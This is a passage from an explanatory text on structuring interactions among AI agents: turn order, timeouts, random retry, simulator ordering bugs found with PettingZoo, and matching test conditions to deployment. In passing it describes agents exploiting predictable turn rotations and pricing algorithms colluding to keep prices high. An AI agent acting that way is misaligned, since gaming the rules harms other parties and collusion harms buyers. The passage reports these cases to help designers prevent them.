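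This is Cursor's account of its own product, and the team changed models and instructions as well as the structure, so we can't tell how much each of these helped. The number of code changes is also a poor measure of their quality. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors because requiring perfect code before every change had slowed the system almost to a halt.

Taking turns is also slow when the agents could work in parallel. If 20 agents each need 15 seconds to choose, a round takes 5 minutes if they take turns but 15 seconds if they choose simultaneously.

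If going first is an advantage, the designer also has to decide how to share it. If two agents alternate the lead in the format choice, each leads 5 times in 10 rounds. If they toss a coin each round instead, there is an 11% chance that one of them leads at least 8 times. Alternating is fairer over a short series, but agents can predict their turns and may delay important requests until they lead. A random order is harder to exploit, as long as neither agent controls the draw.

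### Setting the clock

A collector needs a limit on how long it waits for messages. If healthy agents take between 2 and 20 seconds to answer, a 30-second interval removes the reward for speed, as in a batch auction. A 10-second interval would cause less delay but shut out the slowest agents.

Timeouts involve a similar trade-off. Suppose a healthy agent answers within 10 seconds 99% of the time. With 20 agents and a 10-second timeout, the system will wrongly give up on at least one of them in 18% of rounds. With a 30-second timeout, the system makes fewer mistakes but waits longer for agents that have crashed. If two have crashed, a turn-based round loses a minute because the system waits for each in turn, while a simultaneous round loses at most 30 seconds because the waits overlap.

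The designer also has to choose what happens when time runs out. If a coin toss settles the format at the deadline, both agents have a reason to hold out for it, as in the contest over the shared machine, so it is better to toss the coin at the start.

When two agents claim the same resource at the same moment, the system can make both retry after random delays. If each picks one of k time slots at random, they collide again with probability 1/k. Many computer networks double the number of slots after each collision. With 2, then 4, then 8 slots, the chance that two agents collide on all three retries is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. Doubling also works for larger groups, because it spreads out their retries without anyone having to know how many agents there are.

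Random retry has two weaknesses. An agent that always picks the first slot will usually beat one that follows the rule, and two agents that both do this will collide forever. Copies of a language model also tend to make the same "random" choice. The software around the agents should therefore choose the random delays and enforce them.

Agents can sometimes avoid collisions by discussing their plans first, but this takes time and money. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari let agents in the dining philosophers problem exchange three rounds of messages before each move, deadlock disappeared, but each episode needed four to five times as many calls to the language model.

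### When a simulator changes the game

A designer may intend one structure and accidentally build another. Most software for training several agents together collects an action from each, then updates the world and gives every agent its new observation and reward. This looks like a simultaneous game, but ordinary code carries out the actions one at a time.

*PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who both try to step into the same square. The program processes Alice first because she comes first in its list, so she gets the square. Bob chose his move when the square was empty, but it is full by the time the program carries out his move. He in effect moves second without seeing the first move, and he always loses ties. Agents trained in this world will learn to account for an order the designer never intended.

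The researchers found a real case in an open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clean a river so that apples will grow. An agent cleans by firing a beam, which has a limited range and stops at the first dirty tile it hits. The program always fired the beams in order of the agents' numbers, a bug that nobody noticed for years. In one example, two agents fire towards the same two dirty tiles, but only one is placed so that its beam could reach the far tile. If the other agent fires first, it cleans the near tile, and the longer-reaching beam can then pass over that tile and clean the far one. If the agents' numbers are swapped, the longer-reaching beam goes first and stops at the near tile, so the far tile stays dirty, even though the positions and actions are the same.

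To make the order of moves visible, Terry and colleagues built their PettingZoo software library around a model they call the agent-environment cycle. One agent sees the current state of the world and acts, then the program gives out any resulting rewards and selects the next agent. The environment can also take a turn, for example to move objects that no agent controls. The researchers proved that this model and the usual simultaneous one can represent the same games. The cycle's advantage is that a programmer has to state who acts when and can trace each reward to a particular step.

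This helped them find a problem in Pursuit, in which 8 agents try to surround 30 randomly moving targets. The program moved the agents, then the targets, and only then checked for captures, so a surrounded target could slip away before the agents got their reward. Swapping two lines of code removed this random element. Agents then earned 22% more reward on average with one learning method and 16% more with another. Some of the gain may come from the new rule counting more captures rather than from better learning.

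If each agent in the cycle sees the world after the previous agent has acted, the game is turn-based, not simultaneous, and the second player would always win at matching pennies. To simulate sealed choices, the program has to store the actions and hide them until everyone has chosen. It also needs a fair rule for ties. Stepping through agents one by one is slow with more than about 10,000 agents. PettingZoo offers a parallel version for large groups, but users then have to check again for hidden order effects.

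A simple test is to swap the agents' numbers, repeat the same actions, and see whether the results swap too. Suppose a simulator for the format choice makes the first message binding, but always processes Agent 1 first when messages tie. An agent trained as Agent 1 may learn to insist on its own format because it always leads. If two firms each train their agent as Agent 1 and the two agents are then deployed together, both may insist on their own format and get nothing.

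### What should match in training, testing and deployment

An agent's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use if the two have different structures. The most important features to match are:

- what each agent can see when it chooses, including clues from timing;
- who sets the order, and how the system breaks ties;
- how long a reaction takes compared with the whole interaction;
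- what happens when an agent is late, crashes or refuses to answer;
- whether the agents will meet again, and whether they know which round is the last.

A simulation can run faster than real time, fitting a day of trading into a minute, if it shortens every delay by the same factor. However, many simulators pause while an agent chooses, so the agent in effect reacts instantly. A language model that needs 10 seconds to answer could cooperate well in such a test and then lose out in a live market, where a rival can profit from those 10 seconds. The simulator should keep its clock running while the model thinks, or add the delay afterwards.

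Tests should also vary these features. A rule for returning cooperation may recover from a mistake when moves alternate but not when they are simultaneous, and a team that works well in one fixed order may do badly in another. Shuffling the order, delaying messages and switching off an agent halfway through a task can reveal such problems before deployment.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

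Designers need to find the cause of a failure before changing the structure. Two agents that have stopped working may each hold a lock the other needs, or each may be waiting for the other to volunteer. A fixed order for requesting locks solves only the first problem.

Whether an outcome is a failure also depends on whose interests count. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing algorithms can be harmful.

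| Observed failure | Change of structure | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Collision:** agents make clashing choices | Let one agent lead in full view, or make agents retry after random delays | The leader may gain more; retries take time |
| **Deadlock:** each agent holds what another needs | Make agents request locks in a fixed order, and let locks expire | Some agents wait more often; a slow agent can lose its lock in the middle of a task |
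| **Speed race:** agents spend heavily to be first | Collect messages over an interval and treat them as simultaneous, or draw lots | Everyone waits, and offers may expire; a draw ignores quality |
| **Stalling:** each agent waits for another to act or give in | Assign the role at once, by rule or by lot | The job may go to an agent that is worse at it |
| **Refusal to open:** an agent quits after seeing the result | Count silence as a loss, or take a deposit | Honest agents that crash also pay; someone has to judge who was late |
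| **Collusion:** sellers keep prices high by watching each other | Hide individual prices from rivals, or collect sealed offers | Buyers may find it harder to compare prices, and prices adjust more slowly |
| **Unequal gains:** the same agent always benefits | Rotate the lead, or toss a coin for it | Agents can exploit a predictable rotation; a coin can favour one agent for several rounds and needs a trusted draw |
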